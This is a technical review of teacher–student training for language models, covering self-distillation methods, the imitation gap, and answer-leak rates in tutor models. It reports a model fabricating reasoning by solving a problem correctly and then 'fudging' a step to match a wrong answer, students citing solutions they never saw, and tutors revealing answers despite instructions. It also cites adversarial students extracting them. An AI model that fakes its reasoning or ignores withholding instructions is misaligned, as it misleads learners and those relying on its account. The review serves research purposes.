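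The risk is greater when the student gives only a final answer, because the teacher then has to guess how the student reached it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) asked a model to write reasoning that would produce a student's wrong answer. The model repeatedly solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer, a failure the paper calls "correct-then-fudge". In one case it got 18 and changed it to 36, and in another it got 10 and subtracted from it to reach 4. A teacher that diagnosed its students this way would correct misconceptions they do not have.

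In reinforcement learning, a student that often received misleading hints would also learn to rely less on the teacher. A student that follows such a hint to a wrong answer gets no reward, while one that ignores it and checks its own work may still succeed. The gains from RL²F and social meta-learning suggest that most of the feedback in those experiments was not misleading, but they do not show how often the teacher missed the student's mistake.

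### Explanations that make sense without the solution

The main reply to these objections is that developers can train a teacher to avoid both faults, as Cetin and colleagues did with the reward r_SS − λ r_KL. Written out in full, the term for helping the student and the penalty for relying on the solution are

r_SS = avg log π_S(s) + α min log π_S(s),
r_KL = avg D(π_T ‖ π_S) + α max D(π_T ‖ π_S).

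r_SS takes the average and minimum over the tokens s of the correct solution, and π_S(s) is the probability the student gives each token after reading the question and the explanation. r_KL takes them over the tokens of the explanation, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3 and α to 0.01.

The minimum and maximum keep one bad step from being averaged away among many easy ones. Suppose an explanation has 999 tokens with a divergence of 0.01 and one token, an unexplained leap, with a divergence of 8. The average is only 0.018, but the maximum, weighted by 0.01, adds 0.08, so the leap accounts for most of the penalty. When Cetin and colleagues removed the minimum and maximum, the teacher padded its explanations with repeated steps, which diluted the hard ones, and the student's average score fell from 49.5% to 47.4%.

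They also checked whether the reward picks out good explanations. Before any reinforcement learning, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for each problem, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate student on each rank. Students trained on higher-ranked explanations were more accurate, with a correlation above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations already gave 90% of the improvement that a student gained from the edited reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. A small model with the solution can therefore write useful explanations, but it needs a way to separate them from its poor ones.

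Seeing the solution was part of what made this teacher effective. Cetin and colleagues also trained a teacher of the same size to solve problems from scratch. A student that began with that teacher's unedited reasoning reached 38.6% after its own reinforcement learning, while one that began with the informed teacher's explanations reached 50.5% after the same further training. The informed teacher also wrote explanations for an arithmetic puzzle it had not trained on, and students learned more from these than from direct reinforcement learning on the puzzle.

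However, the penalty does not distinguish between a step that makes sense only in hindsight and a new idea that the student needs. The student may find either one improbable, so the formula penalizes both and relies on r_SS to outweigh the penalty when the step is useful. The method also does not deal with hints that miss the mistake. This teacher is never given a student's attempt, so its hints could not take into account that the second student had already subtracted 315.

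### What informed models do when nothing forbids the answer

In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how much help models that know the answer give when they aren't told to keep it secret. Their benchmark, INT-BENCH, has 1,500 problems, split equally among code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers. The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 43% of them alone. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as teachers, and each went through every problem three times.

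In the Standard condition, the teacher reads the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. At each point it can wait or send a message, but it can send only one message in total. In the Oracle condition, the teacher receives the full reasoning, the student's final answer and a verdict on whether that answer is correct, and then decides whether and where to step in. The name "Oracle" is slightly misleading, since the teacher has the reference solution in both conditions. The Oracle teacher also knows how the attempt turned out.

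Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people, 25 for each condition, to teach the same student on 30 of the brain teasers. They too saw the solutions. The table shows the share of attempts in which the teacher stepped in and how far into the student's reasoning that happened.

| Teachers and problems | Stepped in, Standard | Stepped in, Oracle | Position, Standard | Position, Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
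| Models, all 1,500 problems | 90% | 54% | 18% | 56% |
| Models, 30 brain teasers | 94% | 71% | 24% | 57% |
| People, 30 brain teasers | 74% | 79% | 74% | 63% |

In the Standard condition, GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B intervened on all of them. Gemini 3 Flash intervened less often, and on mathematics it interrupted only 13% of the attempts that would have succeeded. When given the verdict, the models left correct attempts alone more than 97% of the time. People intervened on about 40% of correct attempts in either condition, sometimes to praise the student and sometimes to point out a faulty step on the way to a correct answer.

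The early messages are relevant to backward-built hints. On code debugging, GPT-5.2 wrote its message after an average of 52 characters, or 302 when Teo and colleagues showed it 300 characters at a time. It wrote at the first opportunity, whatever the student had written. After 50 characters a student has rarely had time to make a mistake, so the message can only come from the problem and the reference solution.

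One of the brain teasers is a column of words that changes step by step from BEETROOT to YOURSELF, and the solution is "Be true to yourself". After seeing only the beginning of the student's first sentence, GPT-5.2 explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" and that YOURSELF stays as it is. A human teacher, who had seen far more of the same attempt, told the student to say the phrase out loud. On another puzzle, the student claimed that the letter i appears in "think" but not in "brink", and a human teacher replied only that "brink" contains an i.

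To compare whole sets of messages, Teo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the messages by how much of the solution each revealed. The figures are percentages of all messages on the 30 brain teasers. The last row combines the categories that reveal less, such as rejecting a wrong path or confirming a correct one.

| What the message revealed | People, Standard | People, Oracle | Models, Standard | Models, Oracle |
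|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 5.4 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Answer without full explanation | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Near-solution or strong narrowing | 29.7 | 14.3 | 45.1 | 51.2 |
| Key mechanism | 27.0 | 18.5 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| Part of a worked solution | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Less than any of these | 32.4 | 55.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The models gave the full solution more often than people did, but the human figures represent only six messages in the Standard condition and eight in the Oracle condition. The difference in partial leakage is much clearer. About 97% of the models' messages revealed at least the key mechanism, compared with 68% of people's messages in the Standard condition and 45% in the Oracle condition. Giving the models the outcome of the attempt made them more selective about when to help but hardly changed how much they revealed.

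These figures probably overstate what a teacher would reveal in mathematics. A brain teaser often depends on a single insight, so almost any useful hint comes close to the solution. GPT-5.2 also graded some of its own messages. More importantly, every teacher in the study had the solution, and a model without it might have interrupted just as early, so the comparison cannot show that having the solution caused the excessive help.

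The study also did not forbid the models from revealing the answer, so it does not show them disobeying such a ban. The Standard prompt asked for effective and efficient teaching, which may have encouraged speed. Teo and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-5.2 to guide the student and allow independent reasoning. On code debugging, the model still stepped in every time and just as early. They do not report whether its messages revealed less.

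The help improved the student's answers. In the Standard condition, 25.5% of the messages turned a wrong answer into a correct one and 5.4% did the reverse, for a net gain of about 20 points. In the Oracle condition, the net gain was 30 points, and only 1.2% of the messages turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The set-up partly explains that low figure, since the Oracle teachers seldom interrupted a student who was going to be right.

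Teo and colleagues then made the student answer right after the Standard teacher's message, without further reasoning. The messages became less useful on mathematics. The net gain hardly changed on brain teasers (27 points against 30) and rose from 17 points to 24 on code debugging. Teo and colleagues suggest that the student could often read the solution in the message. This explanation fits the leakage table for brain teasers, but on code debugging a weak student may also have replaced correct answers with wrong ones when it was allowed to keep reasoning.

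The last experiment tested whether the student could apply the help to a new problem. For each of 100 problems per domain, Teo and colleagues generated a new one that required the same skill. The student attempted it with no background, with a record of its own unassisted attempt at the original problem, or with a record of its assisted attempt, including the teacher's message. Compared with no background, the assisted record changed accuracy by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in code debugging and +4 in brain teasers, and the unassisted record changed it by −1, −3 and +3. None of these differences was a reliable improvement, and the assisted record helped by at most one point more than the unassisted record.

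Teo and colleagues suggest that the messages were too specific to the original problem to help with the next one. But the student's weights never changed, and it saw only one earlier problem before each test. A student trained on thousands of dialogues might learn general habits that it cannot learn from a single example in its context.

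## The view that copying an informed teacher trains shortcuts

Critics of distillation argue that a student can learn badly from an informed teacher even if the student never sees the answer, because the teacher's token probabilities suit a model that has the answer and the student will have to work without it.

### What the student cannot copy

Consider a set of tasks that look identical to the student but differ in the privileged information z. The student can't see z, so it needs one distribution π_S(y | x) for all of them, where y is its next token or action. The teacher can use a different distribution, π_T(y | x, z), for each z. Distillation minimizes the average divergence between the two,

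E_z KL(π_T(· | x, z) ‖ π_S(· | x)),

where E_z is the average over z, weighted by how likely each z is given x.

To find out how low this can go, define the average teacher as π̄_T(y | x) = E_z π_T(y | x, z). It mixes the choices that the teacher would make under every possible z. The log ratio inside the divergence then splits into two parts:

log [π_T(y | x, z) / π_S(y | x)] = log [π_T(y | x, z) / π̄_T(y | x)] + log [π̄_T(y | x) / π_S(y | x)].

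Now average both parts over z and over the teacher's choices y. The first becomes the mutual information I(Y; Z | x), which measures how much the teacher's choice reveals about z. The second ratio does not contain z, so averaging over z simply replaces the teacher with the average teacher. The result is

E_z KL(π_T(· | x, z) ‖ π_S(· | x)) = I(Y; Z | x) + KL(π̄_T(· | x) ‖ π_S(· | x)).

Only the second term depends on the student, and training can reduce it to zero by making the student match the average teacher. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove this identity for OPSD in *Self-Distilled RLVR*. In that setting, x includes everything the student has written so far, and the identity holds at every token. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) prove an equivalent result in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*. They add that the average teacher is at least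 as uncertain as the individual teachers are on average, so a student that copies many confident teachers can end up uncertain.

### Four doors and a note

Suppose a room has four doors, and a prize is equally likely to be behind any one of them. A note on a table identifies the right door, but the student has to walk over to read it. The teacher already knows the right door, so it ignores the note and goes straight to the door.

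The average teacher opens each door with probability 1/4 and never reads the note. A student that copies it perfectly does the same and wins 25% of the time. The second term of the identity is then zero, and the loss is at its minimum, which is the mutual information of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A student that read the note would win every time, but its loss would be higher because the average teacher never reads the note.

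Training on the student's own attempts does not solve the problem. If the student happens to read the note, the teacher's next move shows it which door to open, and the student can learn to follow the note. But training on the teacher's probabilities for the first move still makes the student less likely to read the note.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) named the imitation gap in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and proved that a student imitating a teacher with privileged information learns the teacher's average behavior across situations the student can't tell apart. In a four-door version of their example, one door is worth 1 point but opens only with a fixed code, which the agent has to find by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. One of them, which changes at random, is worth 2 points, and opening either of the others loses 2 points. Without privileged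 information, the best policy is to learn the code and collect 1 point every time. An expert that knows which door is worth 2 points opens it at once. A student that copies this expert picks among the unlocked doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. Training the student with rewards afterwards may not help, because it first has to unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance.

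Weihs and colleagues' remedy, ADVISOR, uses an auxiliary model that sees only what the student sees and tries to predict the teacher's action. The student learns mostly by imitation where the prediction succeeds and mostly from reward where it fails. In the room with the note, the auxiliary model could not predict the teacher's first move, so the student could discover through reward that reading the note helps. Once it had read the note, it could safely copy the teacher. ADVISOR did better than imitation, reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two on a set of grid worlds and simulated environments. Weihs and colleagues also found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view of the environment was closest to their own.

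### When the question determines the answer

In mathematics, unlike in the room with four doors, the question determines the answer. If z is the final answer, the mutual information is therefore zero. The average teacher is then the same as the teacher, and the student could match it with enough computation.

Computation can still be a serious obstacle because a language model does only a limited amount of it for each token. The model therefore handles long calculations by writing out intermediate steps. The teacher can write 2,318 immediately because it only has to copy the answer it was given. A student that learns to answer as quickly skips the steps that would have led it to the answer.

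Yang and colleagues apply the information argument to mathematics by taking z to be a worked solution. A question can have many valid solutions, and the teacher's next token may depend on which one it was given. One solution to the running example subtracts the multiples of 15, while another lists all the numbers and adds them up. The student sees only the question, so it cannot tell which solution the teacher has.

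They also argue that the solution should count as uncertain whenever the student cannot derive it, even if the dataset contains only one solution per question. This goes too far, because mutual information does not depend on how hard something is to compute, and better reasoning can close a gap that is due to computation. The gains from predicting critiques in RL²F suggest that students can learn to work out some of what the teacher draws from z.

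A teacher can be hard to copy even when a correct answer is easy to find. *PAST* (2026) proves this with strings of T zeros and ones, where a verifier accepts only all zeros or all ones. The student chooses each digit by a coin flip and succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher has seen the student's complete attempt and repeats that attempt's last digit in every position, so it always succeeds. At each position, the student has not yet written the last digit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Averaged over both possibilities, the teacher's choice is a coin flip like the student's, so distillation changes nothing. The student could succeed by repeating its own first digit, but it can't learn to do so from this teacher.

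By contrast, a student can learn hidden information that stays the same from task to task. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) includes arithmetic problems whose numbers are in base nine, with no mention of this in the questions. The reference solutions consistently use base nine, so every teacher does too, and so does the average teacher. A student can therefore learn the rule without ever seeing a solution. In the four-door example, the door changes each time, so the student has no such rule to learn.

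### What a shortcut looks like

In mathematics, then, a shortcut is often writing like a model that has the answer. Yang and colleagues give an example from a model trained with OPSD. The question was whether a sample mean was within a dollar of the population mean. Although the model had no reference solution, it assumed that the sample contained nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values", and later wrote that the reference solution seemed to contradict its own calculation.

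Less expressed doubt is harder to notice. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced it to the score that each token receives,

log [π_T(y | x, z) / π_S(y | x)].

This score is positive for tokens that the privileged information makes more likely and negative for tokens it makes less likely. Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 after writing 2,633, and the teacher gives it 0.05 because the solution leaves nothing to reconsider. The score is ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, so training makes "wait" rarer. But the student might need that word to go back and catch the double counting. Training also makes the student more likely to skip derivations, because the teacher is less likely to write out steps whose result it already has.

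The mutual information term cannot fully explain these habits. Every teacher has a reference solution, so the average teacher may also refer to one and has little reason to write "wait". A student that matched the average teacher perfectly could learn both habits. The first term of the identity explains why the loss stops falling, but training can also teach shortcuts by reducing the second term. *DemoPSD* (2026) similarly argues that, even without leakage, a student that exactly replicates the teacher "has lost its own capacity for reasoning".

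### Self-distillation from a solution

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced OPSD for mathematics problems that come with worked solutions. Each training step works as follows.

1. The student receives a problem and writes up to 1,024 tokens of a solution.
2. The teacher, a copy of the student with its original weights, receives the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem using its own approach. It writes nothing. Instead, it reads the student's attempt and gives probabilities for the next token at every position.
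3. The algorithm averages the divergence between the two over the attempt and updates only the student's weights.

The instruction is meant to make the teacher think through the solution, although it does so only implicitly while reading.

Zhao and colleagues compared OPSD with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method described earlier, which scores each attempt relative to others on the same problem. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, OPSD did better on every benchmark after the same number of steps while generating far fewer tokens than GRPO, whose attempts could run to 16,000 tokens. GRPO also stalled because more than half of its batches had no differences in reward to learn from within 100 steps. OPSD can still learn from such batches because the teacher scores every token.

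*One Symptom, Three Levers* advises caution about the size of these gains. OPSD's reported score of 43.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with thirty questions, comes from the best checkpoint, but the score at the end of training was 41.1%. One more correct answer in a single run adds over three points. Using fewer tokens also does not necessarily reduce computing time. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B that the review cites, an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2 seconds at an equal budget.

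The algorithm also limits how much each possible next token can add to the loss. Zhao and colleagues added this cap because the teacher and student differed much more on style than on mathematics. But Hossain and colleagues found that once a token's contribution reaches the cap, the loss no longer pushes the student towards that token, and the other terms push the student away from it.

The earlier example of "so" and "minus" shows how this happens. The teacher gives "minus" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, so its contribution is 0.9 × ln 3, or about 0.99. A cap of 0.05 replaces that contribution with a constant, which has no gradient. Only the contribution from "so" still affects the update, which raises the probability of "so" even though the teacher gives "minus" a higher probability. Hossain and colleagues found that this cap affected 29% to 32% of tokens. OPSD can therefore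 fail to transfer the teacher's predictions to the student for reasons unrelated to privileged information.

### Self-distillation from feedback

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, introduces a closely related method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The student makes several attempts at a question, and the environment responds to each one, for example with an error message or a failed test. The same model, now acting as the teacher, reads the question and this response and assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the original attempt. If another attempt at the question succeeded, the teacher sees that attempt in place of the error message, so the method also works when the environment reports only whether an answer is correct.

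In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes code that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." The same model, with this comment in its context, then acts as the teacher, and its predictions differ from the first attempt only at the few tokens that contain the mistake. Unlike a reference solution, the comment is unlikely to make the teacher favor a different way of writing the rest of the code.

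SDPO minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_S ‖ π_T). The identity above does not apply exactly, because the student that minimizes this divergence is a normalized geometric mean of the teachers. But if each teacher in the four-door example leaves a small probability for every other action, the student still mostly picks a door at random. For stability, Hübotter and colleagues replace this divergence with a symmetric one and slowly update the teacher's weights toward the student's.

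With Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the environment gave no written feedback, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% across two models. GRPO was still ahead in three of the ten comparisons after five hours of training, including biology for both models.

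SDPO's answers were up to eleven times shorter than GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues take this as evidence that good reasoning can be brief, and SDPO's higher average accuracy supports that view on these tasks. On harder problems, shorter answers would be a warning sign if the missing text had been used for checking. Accuracy on the training domain alone can't show whether the model has become more concise or lost useful checks.

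### Training the teacher and the student together

The mutual information term is fixed only if the teacher is fixed. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) use a method called π-Distill, which trains the teacher and student at the same time, so the term can change. The teacher and student are the same model with the same weights, and only the teacher's prompt contains z.

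The setting is different from mathematics. Developers often want to train a model on the behavior of a stronger one, but many stronger models hide their reasoning and show only their actions. Penaloza and colleagues use a record of these actions as z. The teacher produces an attempt o with z in its context and receives a reward R. The objectives for the teacher and the student are

J_T = E[R(o)] − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S),

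J_S = E[(π_S(o) / π_T(o)) R(o)] − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S),

where both averages are over the teacher's attempts. Training maximizes α J_T + (1 − α) J_S.

J_T directly updates only the teacher, rewarding it for success and applying a penalty, set by β, for behavior that the student is unlikely to produce. J_S trains the student, without access to z, to make the teacher's successful choices more likely. The ratio π_S/π_T corrects for training the student on attempts produced by the teacher. Setting α to 1 directly trains only the teacher, 0 directly trains only the student, and 0.5 trains both equally. Because they share weights, updating one can also improve the other.

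In the room with the note, this teacher would be penalized for going straight to the right door, since a student without z could not predict the choice. If reading the note did not reduce the reward, the best solution would be for both teacher and student to read it and then open the door it names, which would earn the full reward with no penalty. The objective does not guarantee that training finds this solution, and a model that never tries the note would get no signal that reading it helps. Cetin and colleagues' penalty r_KL serves the same purpose, though in their method the student's weights stay fixed while the teacher learns.

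Penaloza and colleagues tested the method on customer service and travel planning tasks that require software tools. They obtained z from DeepSeek-chat-v3.1's successful attempts, as full tool calls, tool names alone, or hints that the trained model wrote from the record of those attempts. π-Distill outperformed the usual procedure of fine-tuning on DeepSeek's attempts and then applying reinforcement learning, even when that procedure had access to its full reasoning. The result held for three models from two families, and the gains carried over to tool-use tasks outside the training domains.

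They also tested a version of OPSD that adds a reward for success to the divergence from the teacher. It matched or beat the usual procedure in some cases but not in others. Penaloza and colleagues report that models below the frontier often had to learn how to use z before it helped them, which weakens the view that any model with privileged information is a good teacher. In early experiments, training the teacher before the student worked less well than training them together.

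### Measured harm

Yang and colleagues tracked OPSD over 100 training steps with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text. They set z to correct reasoning written by a much larger model. Accuracy on validation questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while the student referred more and more often to solutions it had not been shown. The divergence from the teacher fell briefly and then returned to near its initial level. When the teacher was a larger model without privileged information, the divergence fell steadily. The identity predicts this difference if the mutual information is large.

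Yang and colleagues explain the decline by looking at individual updates. Each update pulls the student towards the teacher for one particular z. That pull is the sum of a pull towards the average teacher and a deviation specific to that z. The deviations average out to zero, but they do not shrink as the student improves, and late in training they dominate the updates. The researchers argue that these deviations teach the student to associate questions with particular reference solutions.

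The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the decline. A hundred steps at the main experiments' batch size of 256 would cover only about a fifth of the training questions, which leaves the student little opportunity to memorize solutions. The student may instead have learned to mention a reference solution because its teacher always had one. Researchers could test this by checking whether the solutions the student cites resemble the real ones. Yang and colleagues also followed the original implementation in training OPSD with a learning rate ten times that of GRPO, and the higher rate may have made OPSD less stable.

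Two further variants support the claim that the teacher's preferences cause the leakage. Training the student only on the teacher's most likely token led to worse leakage than ordinary OPSD. Applying the teacher's judgment only to the student's own most likely token led to the least leakage, but leakage still increased. Despite these problems, OPSD averaged 52.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for the untrained model and 53.9% for GRPO.

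*One Symptom, Three Levers* summarizes several other studies. Kaur and colleagues (2026) found that privileged information lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% (relative) but helped models without extended reasoning. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that students trained by informed teachers expressed less uncertainty and did much worse outside the training domain. Both results could have the same explanation: reasoning models may rely on expressing uncertainty, which training with an informed teacher reduces.

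A student can also improve on average while losing some of its ways of solving problems. The review reports that Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B's teacher correct solutions sampled from the student. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the chance of solving it at least once in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The student's common solutions were the most likely to reach the teacher, so training made them even more common at the expense of rare ones. This loss of variety was not visible in the token probabilities, since the model remained less certain about its next token than a GRPO-trained model with more varied solutions.

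Hossain and colleagues studied where the teacher's advantage comes from. They cut off attempts by Qwen3-1.7B at various points and let the model continue with or without the reference solution. On attempts that had originally failed, the model reached the correct answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The teacher's advantage over the student is therefore largest when the student is failing, and over 70% of OPSD's training attempts did not reach a correct answer.

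However, about 62% of those attempts reached the length limit before giving an answer, so a failed attempt could still contain good reasoning. Much of the divergence also had little to do with mathematics. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 55% came from the format of the teacher's prompt, 15% from the text around the solution, and only about 30% from the solution itself. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the solution's share was 17%.

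### Proposed corrections

Yang and colleagues' correction, RLSD, uses the verifier to decide whether a token should become more or less likely and the teacher to decide by how much. In a successful attempt, tokens that the privileged information supports gain more than the others. In a failed attempt, they lose less. The weight for token y_t is

w_t = (π_T(y_t) / π_S(y_t))^sign(A),

where A is the advantage that GRPO assigns to the whole attempt. RLSD keeps w_t between 0.8 and 1.2 and mixes it with a uniform weight.

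Suppose the teacher gives the token "minus" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3. In a successful attempt, w_t is 3, which the limit reduces to 1.2. Averaging this with 1 gives a weight of 1.1, which raises the token's advantage from +1.7 to about +1.9. In a failed attempt, the weight is 0.9, which changes the advantage from −0.6 to −0.54. The teacher can't turn a penalty into a reward, so the student isn't rewarded for writing tokens to which the teacher gives high probability if the answer is wrong.

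RLSD averaged 56.2% on the five benchmarks, 2.3 points more than GRPO. The gain is surprisingly large, because the teacher could change each token's weight by at most 10%, and its influence fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. Yang and colleagues claim that RLSD is immune to leakage because the teacher never sets the direction of an update. But the teacher still affects which parts of a successful attempt are reinforced most, and "wait" would be reinforced less than the tokens around it.

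Other corrections keep the teacher as a target but adjust its probabilities. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes four of them.

- AR-OPD first gives the teacher only half of the reference reasoning, without the answer, and then adds 60% of the difference that the full solution makes. If the teacher gives "minus" 0.5 with half the reasoning and 0.9 with all of it, the student's target is 0.74. Shortcuts fell by more than 20%.
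- Purified OPSD gives another copy of the model the answer without the problem. Whatever this copy predicts cannot come from reasoning about the problem, so the method removes it from the teacher's signal.
- *DemoPSD* follows the teacher where it roughly agrees with the student and ignores it where they differ too much.
- Anti-SD moves the student away from the informed teacher to encourage exploration.

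DemoPSD's rule can discard good advice, because a large disagreement may mean that the student has made a mistake rather than that the teacher is relying on the answer. In the running example, the teacher and student disagree most where the student forgets to subtract 315. The review reports that DemoPSD did better than GRPO and SDPO, so the rule seems to discard more bad advice than good, at least on the tasks in that study.

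Studies also disagree about whether a teacher works better when its weights follow the student's during training or stay fixed. Zuin and colleagues did 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks to find out why. Performance on the new task rose and then fell as the teacher followed the student more closely, and the best update rate depended on the task and the model. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions by choosing different rates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions worked best for learning most tasks, but it caused more forgetting of general skills than most forms of self-distillation that learned the same amount.

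Hossain and colleagues propose OASIS, in which the student attempts each problem eight times and trains only on the shortest correct attempt. The teacher receives no reference solution, but it does receive another attempt by the same student, usually one that did not reach a correct answer. On three mathematics competitions, the gains over the untrained model, in percentage points, were:

| Model | OPSD | OASIS |
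|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.05 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.98 | 3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.14 | 3.19 |

OPSD's gain almost disappeared in the largest model, while OASIS's remained stable. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's shrinking advantage, since the 4-billion-parameter model recovered half of its failed attempts without help. SDPO's gains on programming grew with model size, so not every form of self-distillation shows this decline. OASIS has to generate much more text, because each step produces eight attempts at each of 64 problems and then trains on at most 32 of them.

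*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reverses this arrangement with SSOPD, a method that gives the teacher the student's shortest correct attempt and trains the student on the beginning of its longest wrong one. On Qwen3-8B, SSOPD averaged 65.6% on the same three competitions, 0.8 points more than OPSD and 1.6 more than GRPO. OPSD did better overall on the smaller models, perhaps because their own correct attempts were less reliable guides than the reference solutions.

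OASIS and SSOPD take opposite approaches to when a student should copy an informed teacher. The student has the most to learn from its failed attempts, but those are also where the teacher relies most on information the student can't see. Successful attempts are safer to train on but contain fewer mistakes to correct. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because SSOPD also keeps GRPO's reward for correct answers, which may protect the student when the teacher's advice is misleading.

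## How often the answer leaks, and what instructions and filters achieve

It is not yet clear how often an informed teacher gives the answer away. Published rates range from 0.3% of cases to 61% of conversations, and few of them measure the same thing.

### Published leak rates

Klissarov and colleagues report the lowest leak rate, with 0.3% of cases flagged on average. They used a string-matching function to search every teacher message for the solution, and a language model judge that read the question, the correct solution and the message to decide whether the message revealed the solution. They credit the low rate to how well the Gemini and GPT models follow instructions.

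Klissarov and colleagues ran the audit on their tests of untrained models, not on the dialogues in which they later trained students. It is also unclear whether a "case" is one message or a whole dialogue. String matching works better for a short answer such as 2,318 than for a program or a grid of colored cells, which a teacher can describe completely without copying any of it. The result on the programming and grid tasks therefore probably depended on the judge, and they do not estimate how many leaks the judge missed.

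*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, from June 2026, reports a broader audit of thirteen open-weight teachers, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. All of them taught the same student, Gemma 4 26B, on olympiad mathematics and language puzzles. The judge read the solution, the student's answer and the teacher's reply. No more than 5% of the replies contained a leak. Teachers without the answer consistently leaked less than teachers that had the answer or the full solution, and the differences were mostly in smaller models. This comparison is the most direct evidence that access to the answer increases leakage. It also suggests that larger models can mostly avoid leaking the answer when the prompt tells them to.

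A tutor model can leak the answer even when it isn't given one, because a capable model can solve the problem itself. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina et al., 2025) tested tutors that saw only the conversation, without a reference solution. According to a Gemma 3 judge, GPT-4o gave away the solution in 35.2% of conversations, Qwen2.5-7B in 29.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B in 61.0%. Qwen2.5-72B probably leaked most because it could solve more of the problems.

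*Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) found the opposite pattern. A Llama tutor with 8 billion parameters gave the final answer word for word in up to about 8% of its hints, but a 70-billion-parameter tutor did so in only about 2%. Both were instructed not to reveal it. The two results are compatible if larger models are better at withholding an answer but also more likely to have one. The rate was higher in languages with little training data, which suggests that tutors follow the instruction less reliably in languages they handle less well.

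Newer models do not clearly leak less. At least two judges flagged 30% of the 599 replies in Kadir's audit, which came from a Gemini 3.5 tutor. They flagged only 3% of an older Gemini 2.5 tutor's replies to the same inputs. The two tutors had different system prompts, so the model may not be the cause of the difference.

Most of these audits used cooperative students. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) shows that a student that presses for the answer can often get it.

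### Messages, dialogues and judges

A small share of leaking messages can mean a large share of leaking dialogues. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* allows ten attempts, so a student that keeps failing receives nine messages. If each message had an independent 5% chance of leaking the answer, 37% of these dialogues would contain a leak (1 − 0.95⁹). At 0.3% per message, the figure would be 2.7%. The 35.2% of conversations in which GPT-4o gave away the solution is therefore closer to a 5% message rate than it looks.

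In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) counted leaks both per hint and per problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, without showing it the answers, to write up to ten hints per problem for a larger model. Only 0.44% of the hints contained the correct answer, but 3% of the problems had at least one such hint. If leaks were independent, ten hints per problem would make that share slightly higher, at 4.3%, so some leaks probably occurred on the same problems.

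The count by problem is the more useful one for judging the main result. With the hints, the larger model solved 39.2% of a set of very hard problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 19.0% without them. Hints that state the answer can account for at most about 3 of those 20 points. The low rate of stated answers is less reassuring about teachers that know the answer, because this model had no answer key and could not solve most of the problems.

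The choice of judge can affect the leak rate even more than the unit. In a second experiment, Kadir had three Gemini models rate the same 480 test dialogues. One flagged 275 of them as leaks (57%), another 41 (9%), and the third 16 (3%).

Three people also rated some of these dialogues, before and after a filter corrected them. Of the 236 versions with clear ratings, a majority of the people judged that 48 leaked the answer. A majority of the model judges flagged five of those 48, about a tenth. The model judges seldom raised false alarms, so their main error was missing leaks.

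If a check caught one leak in ten and never raised a false alarm, a true leak rate of 3% would appear as 0.3%, so a reported leak rate means little without the detector's miss rate. This example is not an estimate for RL²F, because Kadir's raters looked for other faults besides revealed solutions and often disagreed with one another.

String matching can miss leaks and flag harmless hints. A search for "2318" would miss "2,318" and "2,633 minus 315". If the answer were 6, the search would flag any hint that contained the digit, including "Check step 6." *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* reports that its pattern matching produced some false positives.

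### What a search for the final answer misses

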